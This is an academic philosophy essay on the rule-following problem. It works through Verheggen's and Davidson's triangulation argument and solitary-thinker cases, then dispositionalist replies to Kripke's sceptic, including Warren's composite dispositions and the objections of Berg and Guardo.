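Suppose we settle on the link where the rabbit is. The *aspect problem* is to determine which of the rabbit's many properties the word is about. The thing that ran past was a rabbit, but it was also an animal, a brown thing, a moving thing and something to eat. If every rabbit he has seen was brown and running, all his past uses of the word fit "rabbit" and "brown running animal" equally well. Then he sees a white rabbit sitting still and says nothing. Has he overlooked a rabbit, or was he right to stay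 silent because there was no brown running animal? This closely resembles the problem about plus and quus.

Verheggen sets out her argument in thirteen steps, which come down to roughly these eight.

1. What a speaker's most basic words are about depends at least partly on what in the world has typically caused her to use them. This premise is Davidson's.
2. The typical cause is ambiguous in both distance and aspect. This is Davidson's claim too, though Verheggen names the two problems and puts much more weight on keeping them apart.
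3. Nothing about a creature that has always been alone can settle the distance. Two creatures that react to the same object and to each other can settle it, even without language. Davidson holds this; Verheggen calls the wordless kind of interaction *primitive* triangulation and distinguishes it from the *linguistic* kind more sharply than he does.
4. Primitive triangulation does not settle the aspect, because any set of causes has endlessly many properties in common. The speaker must therefore play a part in determining which causes count as the same. Davidson supplies the remark about endless properties, and Verheggen draws the conclusion.
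5. To play that part, the speaker must distinguish what seems to her to be the same from what is the same, so she needs the concept of objectivity. Davidson had often asserted that thought requires this concept. The route to it through the aspect problem is Verheggen's.
6. Two people who talk to each other can have the concept, because they can disagree about something in front of them and settle the matter in a way that isn't simply up to either of them. Davidson had traced the idea of error to reactions that fail to match. Verheggen adds the settling of disputes.
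7. A creature that has always been alone has the only say in any "disagreement" with itself, so whatever seems right to it will be right. The thought is Wittgenstein's, from the case of the diarist, and Verheggen uses it to complete the argument.
8. Only someone who has triangulated linguistically can have a language or thoughts. This is Davidson's conclusion, but he never made explicit that speakers fix their meanings and acquire the concept of objectivity together.

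Verheggen does not think the third step is needed. In her essay in Argumenta's *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (2017), she argues that the distance problem is not genuine, since we can properly describe a creature as reacting to things around it even if it has never met another creature. If she is right, Crusoe can respond to rabbits and not to his own retinas without being any closer to meaning anything in particular by "rabbit". Adding people who all make the same noise at the same moment would not help him either, because they would have the same aspect problem.

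The sixth step is easier to judge with a second person on the island. Suppose Crusoe and Friday have learned to talk to each other, and at dusk they see a brown shape in the grass. Friday says it is a rabbit and Crusoe says it isn't. They walk over and find a stone. Crusoe was right, but saying so did not make him right, and Friday can see this as well as he can. The argument depends mostly on the seventh step, because a Crusoe who had always been alone could also walk over and find a stone.

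In the Argumenta essay, Verheggen argues that two people who work out together what "rabbit" means settle which conditions govern the word, but do not decide when those conditions are met. This is her answer to the worry that they have only replaced a private decision with a joint one. If both take a hare for a rabbit, both are wrong. Her version of Davidson's view can therefore allow an error that everybody shares, which Wright's communal account could not.

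Verheggen once considered, but rejected, the possibility that Friday could fix the meaning of Crusoe's words for him if Crusoe lacked the concept of objectivity. She argues that unless a speaker can distinguish her own correct uses of words from her incorrect ones, we can't really distinguish her from an automaton, and that nobody else can tell which uses are correct for her.

The requirement concerns a speaker's history, so somebody who grew up among other people and is now shipwrecked alone still means what she meant before. She also need not have triangulated on everything she can talk about. According to Verheggen, a speaker could mean table by "table" without ever having triangulated on a table with anyone, provided that she fixed the meanings of some of her other words that way.

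### Why the triangle is not enough

Davidson says repeatedly that triangulation is necessary for thought but not sufficient. Some monkeys, for example, make one sound for a snake, another for an eagle and a third for a lion. The other monkeys climb, hide or run depending on the danger, even if they have not seen it themselves. In *Externalisms*, Davidson adds an African bird that craves honey but can't break into a hive. It flies over human honey-hunters in a pattern that indicates where the hive is, corrects them if they go astray, and eats its share once they have opened it. The bird and the hunters form a triangle with the hive, since both respond to it. But Davidson finds no reason to suppose that the bird has the idea of a false belief or a failed intention.

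The creatures also need language, because without it they cannot make use of their position. As Davidson argues at the end of "The Second Person", each would have to know that the other had the same object in mind, and know that the other knew this too. They can know this only if they communicate. A lioness can respond to a mismatch between her partner and the gazelle, but she can't ask which of them is right.

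Davidson concedes that "add language" is not a very helpful answer to the question of what turns a triangle into thought, since anyone who has a language can already think. A non-circular answer would have to analyse thought in terms that don't presuppose it, and he believes that nobody can do this. The gap between how a learner goes on and how her teacher goes on leaves room for the idea of error to enter the learner's mind as well as the teacher's, but how it gets there is, he says, "probably beyond our powers to tell". So the argument, if it works, shows what a creature that can make mistakes must have been through, but not how to produce such a creature.

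The teacher does not simply hand over a standard, either. Suppose she points at a plywood cow in the first lesson and says "cow", thinking it is real. She has made a mistake by society's standard. But the sound has no meaning for the learner until the first examples give it one, so for the learner the word applies to the plywood cow as much as to real ones. On Davidson's view, the learner can make mistakes or have doubts only later.

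Davidson thinks that what a speaker does shows whether she has mastered a word or is merely copying other people. A speaker who has mastered the word is willing to change what she says because further observations count against it, and not just because other people say something else.

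## Could a solitary creature correct itself?

Arthur, the superdog in Donald Weiss's story, seems to change what he does because of something he has observed, which is what Davidson asks of a speaker who has mastered a word. Weiss describes him as believing that metals soften in fire, until a shiny one twice fails to and he sits down, then builds a bigger fire. No other creature is there to disagree with him, and he doesn't know that people are watching him through one-way mirrors.

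Arthur did not decide whether the metal bent. Yet Verheggen's argument implies that he could not have been wrong about the metal, because only he can settle a disagreement with himself.

### The metal and the heaps

When Arthur first took the metal out of the fire, he was ready to hammer it, but it did not give. There already appears to be a gap between how things seemed to him and how they were.

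Davidson could accept that the metal resisted and that Arthur then did something different, but he would deny that this alone shows that Arthur believed anything. In his comparison, someone who knew nothing about missiles might say that a heat-seeking missile wanted to destroy an aeroplane and believed it could do so by turning left. That person might have no better explanation, and might even be justified in giving this one, but would be wrong. Davidson grants that many animals behave far more like us than missiles do, and that we often can't explain what they do without mentioning beliefs and desires. He still thinks that such explanations are much stronger than the behaviour requires.

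Arthur's fifteen minutes of stillness particularly impress Weiss, and they are some reason to think that Arthur worked something out. If failure merely agitated him until he piled on wood, that would explain the bigger fire, but not the stillness or his going straight to something that worked. But he may have worked out only that the metal needed more heat, without thinking about his own earlier belief, so the stillness is poor evidence that he has the concept of belief. This is also awkward for Davidson, who holds that a creature without that concept has no beliefs, because it is not obvious why a creature would have to think about itself to work out that a metal needs more heat.

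An addition to Weiss's story raises a harder problem. Suppose Arthur sorts his metals into two heaps, with those he has softened on the left and those he has failed to soften on the right. He puts the shiny metal on the right after his second failure, then moves it to the left when the bigger fire softens it. Whether he has corrected a mistake depends on what the right-hand heap is for. If it is for metals that no fire will soften, he has. If it is for metals that his usual fire will not soften, the metal already belonged there, and moving it was the mistake. All his earlier sorting fits both rules, because he had never built a bigger fire. This is the aspect problem again, since the metal's bending doesn't determine which rule he was following.

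*Triangulating on Thought and Norms* (Ludwig 2020) quotes a similar example from Verheggen's book. A solitary creature has often found blackberries in a certain bush, and one day it finds none. It might conclude that this is the same bush, now bare, or that it made a wrong turn. Verheggen says that nothing obliges it to draw one conclusion rather than the other, and that whichever it draws will be correct according to the creature. Ludwig asks in reply whether the consequences of wrong decisions don't often show them to be wrong.

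Consequences often do correct a solitary creature. If Arthur decides that his fire was too small, he can build a bigger one and find out whether he was right. But consequences can't help him choose between the two rules for his right-hand heap, because the rules differ only in where he should put the metal, not in how it will behave.

### Would a companion help?

Ludwig thinks a second creature would not solve the problem. In his example, a quantum fluke assembles an exact physical duplicate of an ordinary person out of sand, sea water and coconuts on a desert island beach. The duplicate, Robin, has no past, but she behaves just as the original would. She seems to pick blackberries, grumbles when they run out, and arranges rocks to spell "HELP". If somebody landed, she would greet him in what sounded like fluent English.

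We would naturally interpret Robin as we would the person she duplicates. Ludwig allows, for the sake of argument, that some radically different interpretation might also fit everything she does and would do. In that case her behaviour doesn't determine what she thinks. He then adds Friday, a duplicate of the same person's best friend, on the other side of the island. The two meet and argue about whether they have been to a particular bush before. Their natural interpretations already fitted each other before they met. If each also has a radical interpretation, Ludwig says, we should expect those to fit each other too, and the pair's behaviour will then be as ambiguous as Robin's was.

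The same thing happens if we give Arthur a companion. She sees the shiny metal bend, pushes it onto the left-hand heap, and pushes it there again when he puts it back. Eventually he leaves it there. Their dispute and agreement fit the rule that the right-hand heap is only for metals that no fire will soften. Since neither of them has ever burned anything except wood, they also fit the rule that the heap is only for metals that no *wood* fire will soften, much as people who had found agreement about sums had also found quagreement.

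Ludwig doesn't claim to have proved that the radical interpretations will always fit together. They face an extra constraint, because they have to make sense of everything the two creatures do to each other as well as what they do to bushes and metals. But if we reinterpret both creatures in the same way, their disagreements remain disagreements, so it is hard to see why this constraint should rule out every alternative.

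He concludes that Davidson faces a choice. If Robin's behaviour doesn't determine her thoughts, adding Friday won't help, and we must stop assuming that anything of this kind determines what creatures think. If her behaviour does determine her thoughts, Robin has thoughts even though she has never met anyone. Davidson could then say that a thinker must be *able* to speak to others and interpret them, but not that she must have done so.

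Robin meets this weaker requirement because she would talk to her first visitor. Arthur has no language, so he meets it only if being able to learn one is enough.

### From whose point of view?

Verheggen objects that Ludwig describes these creatures' behaviour from outside and asks which interpretations fit it. In her view, an interpreter also has to solve the aspect problem, and can do so only by interacting with the creature. So, on this view, the people behind the one-way mirrors could not interpret Arthur alone, or Arthur and a companion. Verheggen therefore rejects the idea that being interpretable is enough. She also complains that we are simply to imagine Robin making noises that we can hear as English, without any indication of what about Robin made a language possible.

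Verheggen asks how a solitary creature could come to distinguish, from its own point of view, what seems to be so from what is so. Ludwig objects that this assumes too much, since a creature that can wonder which of its responses is correct can already think. Verheggen answers that she assumes the solitary creature has thoughts only to show that it can't have them.

Applied to Arthur, the argument starts from the assumption that he first thinks the metal will not soften and later thinks it has softened. To have the concept of objectivity, he would have to settle this disagreement with himself in a way that was not simply up to him. He can't, so he lacks the concept. Since nobody can have thoughts without it, he had no thoughts after all.

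Granting something in order to refute it is not circular. But if Arthur thinks that this metal will not soften, his thought is false when the metal softens, whatever he says. Being the only judge doesn't make his judgements true, just as the only witness to an accident can still misremember it. To get from "Arthur is the only judge" to "whatever seems right to Arthur is right", Verheggen would have to assume what she set out to prove, that Arthur had no definite thought for the metal to falsify.

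Verheggen could say instead that Arthur alone decides which rule he is following, but not what the metal does. This is more plausible, because nobody holds him to the rule he started with. But she says that two people settle which conditions govern a word without deciding when those conditions are met. If that is a good answer for two people, we need to know why Arthur can't settle what his right-hand heap is for and then discover that he has put the wrong metal on it. The remaining difference is that he can change the rule whenever he likes, while a companion could refuse to accept the change.

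So whether Verheggen's reply begs the question depends on whom she is answering. Someone who agrees that a thinker must grasp the difference between seeming right and being right must explain how Arthur could have grasped it. But the reply begs the question against anyone who thinks that facts about Arthur could give him a standard even if he never grasped that difference, because they have no reason to describe the case from his point of view.

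### Arthur on Monday and Arthur on Tuesday

Blackburn (1984) argues in *The Individual Strikes Back* that one person over time has whatever resources a community has. He writes that the members of a community "stand to each other as the momentary time-slices of ...". Kripke's sceptic asks what it is for Arthur on Tuesday to be faithful to the rule he followed on Monday, and he can equally ask what it is for two members of a community to follow the same rule.

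If the members reply that they simply regard one another as following the same rule, Arthur can likewise regard himself on Monday and himself on Tuesday as following the same rule. They might say instead that their agreement makes an answer correct. Blackburn points out that agreement does set the standard in an orchestra without a score. If most of the players are playing notes from the chord of C major, someone who plays a C sharp is wrong by the orchestra's standard. But if everyone else suddenly began saying that 57 + 68 is 5, a person who went on saying 125 would not be wrong.

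To explain what would give Arthur a standard, Blackburn takes from Wittgenstein the idea of a *practice*, something that one can do well or badly and in which success matters. He borrows an example from the British philosopher Michael Dummett, in which a Crusoe, alone since birth, finds a Rubik's cube on the shore and learns to solve it. This Crusoe can solve it whenever he wants, though perhaps only with diagrams he has drawn.

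Kripke would say that when we describe this Crusoe as following rules, we take him into our community. Blackburn answers that we are also the ones who imagine a tree on the island, but this doesn't make the tree depend on us. Davidson takes the opposite view in a footnote replying to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who had argued that Kripke contradicts himself by allowing Crusoe to follow rules. Davidson says that perhaps Kripke does, but that Chomsky is wrong to think a "pure" Crusoe, who has never communicated with anyone, is possible.

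The cube example shows less than Blackburn suggests. Solved and unsolved cubes are obviously different, but so are metals that bend and metals that don't, and that difference doesn't make either kind of metal correct. Crusoe has misread his diagram only if something makes one way of reading it correct.

Blackburn has a better argument about the diarist. He thinks her difficulty is that her "S" has no use, not that she is alone. She writes it in the calendar and, as far as we know, forgets about it. When Wittgenstein does give the sign a use, he chooses a public one, predicting her blood pressure. He does not consider that she might use it for herself, to predict when the sensation will return or to have more pleasant sensations. In a project like this, Blackburn writes, "system soon enforces recognition of fallibility," so it would be ludicrous for her to think that whatever seems right is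 right.

Arthur's heaps could have a use of this kind. Suppose he goes to the left-hand heap whenever he wants something to hammer into a hook. One day the piece he picks up will not bend, and he has to revise something. He may have put it on the wrong heap, or his fire may be low. If the fire is as hot as ever and the next piece from the heap bends easily, he has less reason to blame the fire. (Philip Pettit builds a whole account of rule-following on how a thinker resolves such discrepancies.)

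The obvious reply is that a later verdict has no more authority than an earlier one. When Arthur moves a piece of metal on Tuesday, he overrules his verdict from Monday. If the new verdict is right only because it seems right to him on Tuesday, he is like someone who checks the morning paper by buying a second copy of it. A companion, unlike Arthur's earlier self, could object to the new verdict and keep objecting.

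But the agreement Arthur and his companion finally reach is only another verdict, and they can both be wrong. Verheggen accepts this, since on her account two people who take a hare for a rabbit are both mistaken. So the companion's objection can't be what *makes* Arthur's sorting wrong. It makes his mistake harder to ignore, which is very useful to a creature that already has a standard, but that doesn't show he couldn't have one without her.

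Blackburn finds another argument for the community view in the work of Christopher Peacocke. If we look only at an individual, we find that he is disposed to count some cases as falling under a rule and others as not, but the same is true of someone who falsely believes he is following a rule. *The Epistemology of Self knowledge and the Presuppositions of Rule following* claims that a popular argument for community views overlooks how much self-knowledge rule-following already requires. If someone were repeatedly wrong about her own intentions, we would doubt that she had intentions rather than conclude that she had many she didn't know about. So even if Arthur could not be wholly mistaken about whether he was following a rule, this would not be true only of solitary creatures. He could still be wrong about whether a particular piece of metal fitted the rule.

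Blackburn thinks the possibility of a mistake comes from a person's attitude to his own projects, in which he treats any particular judgement as one that might turn out to be mistaken. We couldn't find that possibility in his head or behaviour. This attitude is close to Davidson's concept of objectivity, although Blackburn thinks a person can have it without company. Arthur may not have this attitude, and Weiss and Davidson disagree about whether he does.

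### Reaching into the stream

The American philosopher Tyler Burge thinks a creature can be wrong without taking any attitude to its own judgements. He argues, most fully in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), that many animals with no language and no idea of error perceive the world accurately or inaccurately.

Burge draws on the psychology of vision. As Arthur walks towards the shiny metal, its image on his retinas grows, but he doesn't see the metal as growing. His visual system represents its size and shape as much the same, even as the light reaching his eyes changes. Psychologists call this *perceptual constancy*, and Burge uses it to distinguish perception from mere sensitivity to stimulation. A sunflower that turns with the sun is sensitive to light but doesn't perceive anything.

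Now suppose the metal is at the bottom of a stream. Water bends light, so the metal looks nearer the surface than it is, and Arthur reaches too high and misses. On Burge's account, Arthur perceives the metal's position inaccurately, even if nobody tells him so and he never thinks about it. What his perception represents depends on a long history of dealings between animals of his kind and the things around them, and psychologists have to mention those things to explain how he sees and what he does. Robin has no such history, so she is a harder case for Burge. If Burge is right, the answer to the distance problem is that Arthur sees the metal, not the state of his own retinas, and this answer doesn't require a second creature.

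Burge thinks that philosophers like Davidson confuse the ability to represent a metal that exists regardless of what one thinks with the ability to understand that it exists regardless of what one thinks. He sees no reason why a creature should need that understanding to represent the metal.

Davidson argues the other side in "The Emergence of Thought". Mice are very good at telling cats from trees, lions and snakes, but he denies that this shows they have the concept of a cat. He thinks a creature with that concept must be able to make sense of misapplying it, by judging something to be a cat when it isn't. Burge can accept the point about mice and still reply that this is at most a requirement for judging, and that Arthur can misperceive the metal without judging anything.

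After missing the metal, Arthur might reach lower and get it. He would then have responded to his failure, but perhaps only by adjusting his movements, as people do without thinking when they wear glasses that shift everything to one side. Or he might put a stick in the water and take it out several times, as if to find out whether water makes things look different from how they are. This would be much better evidence that he distinguishes where the metal looked to be from where it was. On Burge's account, Arthur has a standard of his own as soon as he misperceives the metal. To hold himself to that standard, he would need to do something more like the experiment with the stick.

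Burge's argument doesn't settle what Arthur's heaps are for, because Arthur can see where a metal is but can't see that no fire will soften it. A sceptic could also ask why Arthur's vision represents places rather than some quus-like alternative that matches them everywhere he and his ancestors have looked. Burge can answer that psychologists don't need the alternative to explain anything. That is a good reason not to believe the alternative, but Kripke's sceptic asked what fact would make it false.

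### What a defender of solitary standards must reject

Davidson and Verheggen need two claims to show that a lifelong Crusoe or an Arthur could have no standard of correctness. They hold that a creature has no standard unless it understands that it may be wrong, and that it can come to understand this only by communicating with another creature. A defender of solitary standards has to reject at least one of these claims.

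Burge denies that a standard requires this understanding. If Burge is right, Arthur can have a standard of his own, at least for what he sees, even if he never holds himself to it. Blackburn and Ludwig deny that the understanding has to come from communication, and on their view Arthur could in principle learn from fires and hooks that he makes mistakes. Of the two claims, the one about communication looks weaker. Davidson supports it with an analogy rather than an argument, and Verheggen infers too quickly that someone who has the only say about what is correct must always be right.

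Rejecting either claim still leaves open which rule Arthur was following when he put the shiny metal on the right-hand heap. One response is to reject the assumption that a creature's thoughts must depend on something we can specify independently of them. Ludwig objects that Davidson's case for this assumption is circular, because it relies on the claim that thought requires language, and Davidson needs the assumption to establish that claim. Verheggen finds no argument for the assumption in Davidson's writings, but she thinks that giving it up too soon would mean accepting as a brute fact that anyone thinks about anything. A defender who keeps the assumption has to find something about Arthur himself that determines which rule he was following. The most obvious candidate is what he would do with a metal that softened only in a fire hotter than wood can make.

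## Can a system's own dispositions determine what counts as its mistake?

Arthur has never made a fire hotter than burning wood, but there may still be a fact about what he would do with a metal that softened only in a hotter fire. If he would move it to the left-hand heap, the right-hand heap was for metals that no fire will soften. If he would leave it in the right-hand heap, that heap was for metals that no wood fire will soften. His disposition would fit only one of the two rules, even if he never gets the chance to show it.

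Dispositionalists answer Kripke's sceptic in the same way. Nobody had ever asked the woman for 68 + 57, but if somebody had, she would have said "125" and not "5". On the simplest version of their view, this is the kind of fact that makes it true that she meant addition:

$$S \text{ means } f \iff \text{for every input } x,\ S \text{ would answer } f(x) \text{ in conditions } C$$

In her case, *f* is addition and each input is a pair of numbers. *C* describes the circumstances in which somebody asks her. For now, we suppose only that she is awake and can hear the question.

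If this view is right, the standard for her answers is her own, because it depends only on her. A machine could have such a standard too, since even an adding machine has dispositions. Kripke objected that speakers have too few dispositions, that some of these are dispositions to make mistakes, and that what someone would say is not the same as what she ought to say.

### Sums too long to finish

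A person who read ten digits a second for eighty years, without sleeping, would read about 25 billion digits. Nobody is disposed to answer a sum much longer than that, because they would die before they finished reading it. Kripke therefore redefines quus so that it agrees with addition for every pair of numbers small enough for the person to have any disposition to add, and gives 5 for all other pairs. Every answer the person would give then fits quus as well as it fits addition.

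Blackburn replies that ordinary dispositions also cover situations that will never happen. A glass would decay long before anyone got it to Alpha Centauri, but we can still say it would break if something struck it there. He suggests that, similarly, the woman's answer to an enormous sum is the one she would reach by repeating the procedures she already uses.

The philosopher Paul Boghossian doesn't accept the comparison. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that a glass on Alpha Centauri would be the same sort of object as a glass on Earth, while a woman who could answer a long enough sum would need a brain the size of the universe. That brain would also let her beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would conclude that she has the potential to be world champion.

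Jared Warren offered a reply in 2020 that doesn't require a bigger brain. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, explains it with the sum 1,091 + 2,906. Most people don't know the answer offhand, but they would reach 3,997 by adding 1 and 6, then 9 and 0, and so on. With trillion-digit numbers they would die before finishing, but for each column they have a disposition to write down the right digit if they get that far. Warren says that someone with all these linked dispositions has a *composite disposition* to give the sum.

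This is promising because the school method of addition divides every sum into small steps. Each column has two digits to add and a carry of either 0 or 1, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. If the woman is disposed to deal correctly with those cases and to move one column to the left each time, her dispositions fix an answer for numbers of any length. She will never reach the trillionth column, but if we gave her its two digits and the carry, she would do what she does at the third. A machine that runs out of memory could have a composite disposition in the same sense.

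But the woman is also disposed to get tired and eventually to die, and Warren has to explain why these dispositions don't count. Some philosophers have compared such obstacles to packing material. A glass wrapped in foam is still fragile, even though the foam keeps it from breaking. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, reject this comparison because at least some of the obstacles are relatively permanent and belong to the person herself, whereas the foam is not part of the glass.

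Warren doesn't need to claim that the woman is disposed to finish every sum, but he does need a reason for basing what she means on the column steps alone. That reason can't be that those steps yield the right answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts that his answer to the problem of long sums depends on solving the problem of mistakes.

### Mistakes that repetition exposes

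The encyclopedia gives the example of Smith, who always forgets to carry. When somebody asks him for 19 + 19, he adds the nines, writes 8, forgets the 1 and answers "28". We want to say he is wrong. But if his dispositions determine what he means by "+", he means a function like addition but without carrying, and "28" is correct. By the same reasoning, any mistake that someone made consistently enough would count as correct.

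The obvious remedy is to define *C* more carefully, counting only what people would say when they are rested, sober and paying attention. Kripke replies that the definition must not assume what it is meant to explain. If we define *C* as the conditions in which Smith gives the sum, we have assumed that the sum is what he ought to give. We might instead say that someone with unlimited time and attention would answer in accordance with what she means. This is probably true, but would be equally true if she meant quus.

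Boghossian argued in *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989) that it is very hard to specify *C* without this kind of circularity. Suppose a rested, sober woman with good eyesight sees a hare in good light and says "rabbit" because a neighbour has told her that there are no hares in the county. Her mistake comes from a false belief, so *C* has to exclude that belief. But countless other beliefs could lead her to call a hare a rabbit, and we can't list them all in advance. We could exclude every belief that would make her misapply the word, but then we would be using the notion of misapplication to explain misapplication.

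Some mistakes are easier to deal with. Imagine an adder called Anna who slips at random on 3% of her sums, even when she is rested. A slip on one try makes a slip on the next no more likely. If she does the same sum five times, the probability that at least three of her answers are wrong is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}(0.03)^k(0.97)^{5-k} \approx 0.00026$$

or about 0.026%. Even then, the wrong answers would usually differ from one another, so it is rarer still for a single wrong answer to win a majority. If Anna answers 68 + 57 with "115" once and "125" four times, her own dispositions pick out "115" as the slip. We don't have to mention addition, and nobody else has to correct her.

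Anna's tries are independent of one another, so comparing them differs from what the man does who buys several copies of the morning paper to check that it is true, though the two may seem alike. His copies all come from the same press, so a misprint in one will be in the others as well. If the dispositionalist is right, Anna's tries are also more than evidence, because the answer she is disposed to give on most tries is what makes "115" a mistake.

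Warren's own account takes this approach, with three conditions. He holds that someone means addition by "+" if her disposition to give the sum is *general* (she gives it in the overwhelming majority of cases) and *stable* (checking and rechecking tend to produce the same answer). The circumstances must also be *normal*, meaning that nothing inside or outside her is interfering with how her mind works.

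In *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, Berg (2025) finds difficulties with each condition. People would answer differently without oxygen, but this doesn't explain why we say that a lack of oxygen interferes with their thinking, rather than that oxygen does. Warren appeals to the circumstances in which human cognition evolved, which go beyond any individual's dispositions.

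As for generality, Berg points out that a word can have two meanings. Someone who nearly always uses "bank" for a financial institution can occasionally use it for the side of a river. So if a woman who nearly always gives the sum once says "5", the rarity of that answer alone doesn't show that it was a mistake. She might have meant quus on that occasion.

Berg's objection to the stability condition uses prime numbers. Suppose a woman tries 68 + 57 over and over, and always answers "125". The sceptic suggests that by "+" she means quus on prime-numbered tries (the 2nd, 3rd, 5th, 7th and so on) and addition on the rest. If so, she has been wrong on 25 of the first 100 tries, 168 of the first 1,000 and 78,498 of the first million. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, so the proportion of wrong answers tends to zero, and the stability condition doesn't exclude the sceptic's suggestion.

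Warren could reply that addition fits this woman's answers better than the sceptic's function does, since it fits all of them. But if the best fit decides what people mean, Smith means addition without the carrying, because that function fits all of his answers. Anna's case raises a smaller difficulty, because Berg states the stability condition in terms of single attempts, and about 3% of her answers will still be wrong however long she goes on. To count her as meaning addition, we have to look at the answer she settles on after checking.

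### Finding the right conditions by disagreeing

In *The Reality of Rule-Following* (1990), Philip Pettit proposes that speakers discover the favourable conditions when their verdicts conflict, and that we should not try to list those conditions in advance.

Suppose a woman buys a scarf she thinks is black, but at home it looks blue. She assumes that the scarf hasn't changed and that at least one of her judgements was wrong, so she looks for something that could have misled her. Back at the shop, she sees that other blue things look black under its lamps, and from then on she discounts her judgements of colour there. She also looks for a cause when her judgements conflict with other people's, and may learn that a friend is colour-blind. For Pettit, the favourable conditions are those that people don't end up discounting when they resolve discrepancies in this way. The woman doesn't need a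 theory of what those conditions are, and we can describe what she does without first saying which things are blue.

This is a good reply to the demand for a list. It also explains how the woman who called a hare a rabbit could be wrong even though she was sober and in good light. If she talked to people who had seen hares there, or looked more closely at the animal's ears, she would discount what she had said and give up the belief that misled her.

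The sceptic can still ask why "blue" and "black" were in conflict at all, since they might be compatible if she had meant something by "black" that covers blue things under shop lamps. She does treat the two verdicts as incompatible, but in doing so she already treats her words as answerable to some standard. Pettit's account is therefore more persuasive as a description of how a speaker holds herself to a standard than as a reduction of the standard to tendencies that we can describe without mentioning meaning. It also requires a discrepancy to turn up, and some mistakes never produce one.

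### The adder who drops the carry

Ruth adds short numbers correctly, but always drops the carry when either number has four or more digits. She answers 68 + 57 with "125". When she adds 2,748 and 1,536, she writes 4 for 8 + 6, 7 for 4 + 3, 2 for 7 + 5, and 3 for 2 + 1. Her answer is 3,274, but the sum is 4,284.

If Ruth does this sum five times, she will get 3,274 each time. She is rested, nothing is interfering with her, and rechecking only confirms the answer. On Warren's conditions, she uses "+" to mean a function that matches addition for short numbers but leaves out the carrying for longer ones, not addition itself, and by that standard she has made no mistake.

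We may be reluctant to accept this, and there is more to Ruth than her answers to whole sums. Suppose she splits the same sum into smaller ones:

$$748 + 536 = 1{,}284 \qquad 2{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 3{,}000 \qquad 3{,}000 + 1{,}284 = 4{,}284$$

She will get all three right, because she carries when adding short numbers, as in the first, and the other two need no carrying. The two ways of doing the sum give different answers, although she has followed her usual habits in both. Counting would reveal the same discrepancy, because if she put 2,748 beans and 1,536 beans into one heap and counted them carefully, she would get 4,284.

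If Ruth responds by looking at her column sum again, saying that she forgot the carry, and carrying from then on, we have good reason to say that she was adding badly. If she instead keeps 3,274 and says that nobody should expect the parts of a long sum to give the same result as the whole, it is much more plausible that she is computing something else. Her reply would be consistent, because the function that fits her answers does give different results when she splits the numbers. If she has no tendency to respond in either way, her dispositions give us no reason to prefer addition.

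So a dispositionalist can distinguish a bad adder from someone who computes a different function, but only by looking at how they correct themselves as well as what they answer. Kripke anticipated this move and gave two reasons to doubt it. Some people persist in an error however often others correct it, and some give up a right answer when someone confidently offers them a wrong one. If we count only the corrections that lead towards the right answer, we assume the standard of correctness that the dispositions were supposed to determine.

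His second reason is less damaging when the discrepancies come from Ruth's own work. A suggestible person's final answer depends on who spoke to her last, but Ruth may arrive at 4,284 without prompting, whether she starts with the columns, the smaller sums or the beans. We can describe this pattern without saying that 4,284 is the right answer.

Guardo argues that even a pattern like this would leave unanswered the most important question, which is why one disposition should determine what a person means while another only shows how they go wrong. His objection, which he calls the *Privilege Argument*, draws on remarks by Boghossian and the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi. People have one disposition to answer a sum when sober and may have another when drunk, and both are real dispositions that they have now. Similarly, Ruth is disposed to write 3,274 and also to withdraw it after counting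 the beans, and a dispositionalist must explain why the second disposition has authority over the first.

Showing that the favoured dispositions match addition isn't enough. Guardo says that Warren's other arguments, if they succeed, show only that we are not hopelessly wrong about most of our words *if* our stable answers in normal conditions are correct. They don't show that those answers are correct. He compares this further claim with the claim that general knowledge, such as knowing that elephants have trunks, is stored in the neocortex. Neuroscientists support the claim about the neocortex with evidence from patients with brain lesions and from brain imaging, and they have at least a rough idea of how it could store such knowledge. Dispositionalists should similarly explain how having certain dispositions could amount to meaning something.

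Ruth's readiness to withdraw her answer partly provides such an explanation. When she counts the beans and withdraws her answer of 3,274, Ruth herself gives priority to one of her dispositions, so the theorist doesn't have to choose it for her. But Guardo can ask why her giving it priority should make it right, since people sometimes talk themselves out of correct answers.

The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1983 that what a speaker means doesn't depend only on the speaker. Some functions and properties are more natural than others, which makes them better candidates for what people mean. Lewis called quadding "worse by a disjunction". The same is true of a rule that carries with short numbers but not with long ones, so even if Ruth never noticed any discrepancy, she might count as a bad adder. Boghossian doubts that the same notion of naturalness can cover both physical properties and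 mathematical functions.

Smith, who never carries, is also a harder case for Lewis than Ruth is. Adding each column separately and keeping only the last digit is a perfectly regular procedure, and cipher clerks once used it on purpose. A clerk who wrote "28" under 19 and 19 was doing her job properly. It isn't obvious that we could tell from naturalness, or even from a long list of answers, that Smith was doing his job badly.

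### What she would say and what she ought to say

Kripke's remaining objection would apply even if dispositionalists could find the right conditions. On their view, the woman *will* answer "125" in those conditions, but it doesn't follow that she *should*. Salt has a disposition to dissolve in water, but when something prevents it from dissolving, we don't say it has failed to do as it ought.

Hattiangadi, like Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, answers that meaning doesn't create any such "ought". A parcel too heavy for the cheapest postal rate fails to meet a standard, but this is simply a fact about its weight, and nobody is obliged to make it lighter. Hattiangadi distinguishes what is *normative* from what is merely *norm-relative* in this way. On her view, a use of a word can be correct or incorrect without obliging anyone to do anything. If a woman calls a blue cup "green", she has said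 something false. Whether she ought not to have said it depends on other matters, such as whether she was lying or telling a joke.

The philosopher Daniel Whiting defends the opposite view, that meaning does create an obligation, though other considerations can outweigh it. Guardo imagines that the Society for Postmodern Mathematics will break your legs if you answer "125". People who think that meaning is normative claim only that you have a reason to answer "125" that doesn't depend on what you want. They don't have to say that you should answer it despite the threat.

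If there is no such reason, dispositionalists don't have to explain it, and Kripke's third objection largely reduces to his second. Dispositionalists still have to find something in a person's dispositions that makes "125" correct and "115" incorrect. Guardo's objection also still applies, because it relies only on a conditional "ought". If the woman wants to tell the truth about 68 + 57, she ought to say "125". Guardo asks why people who care about the truth ought to give the answer she would give when rested.

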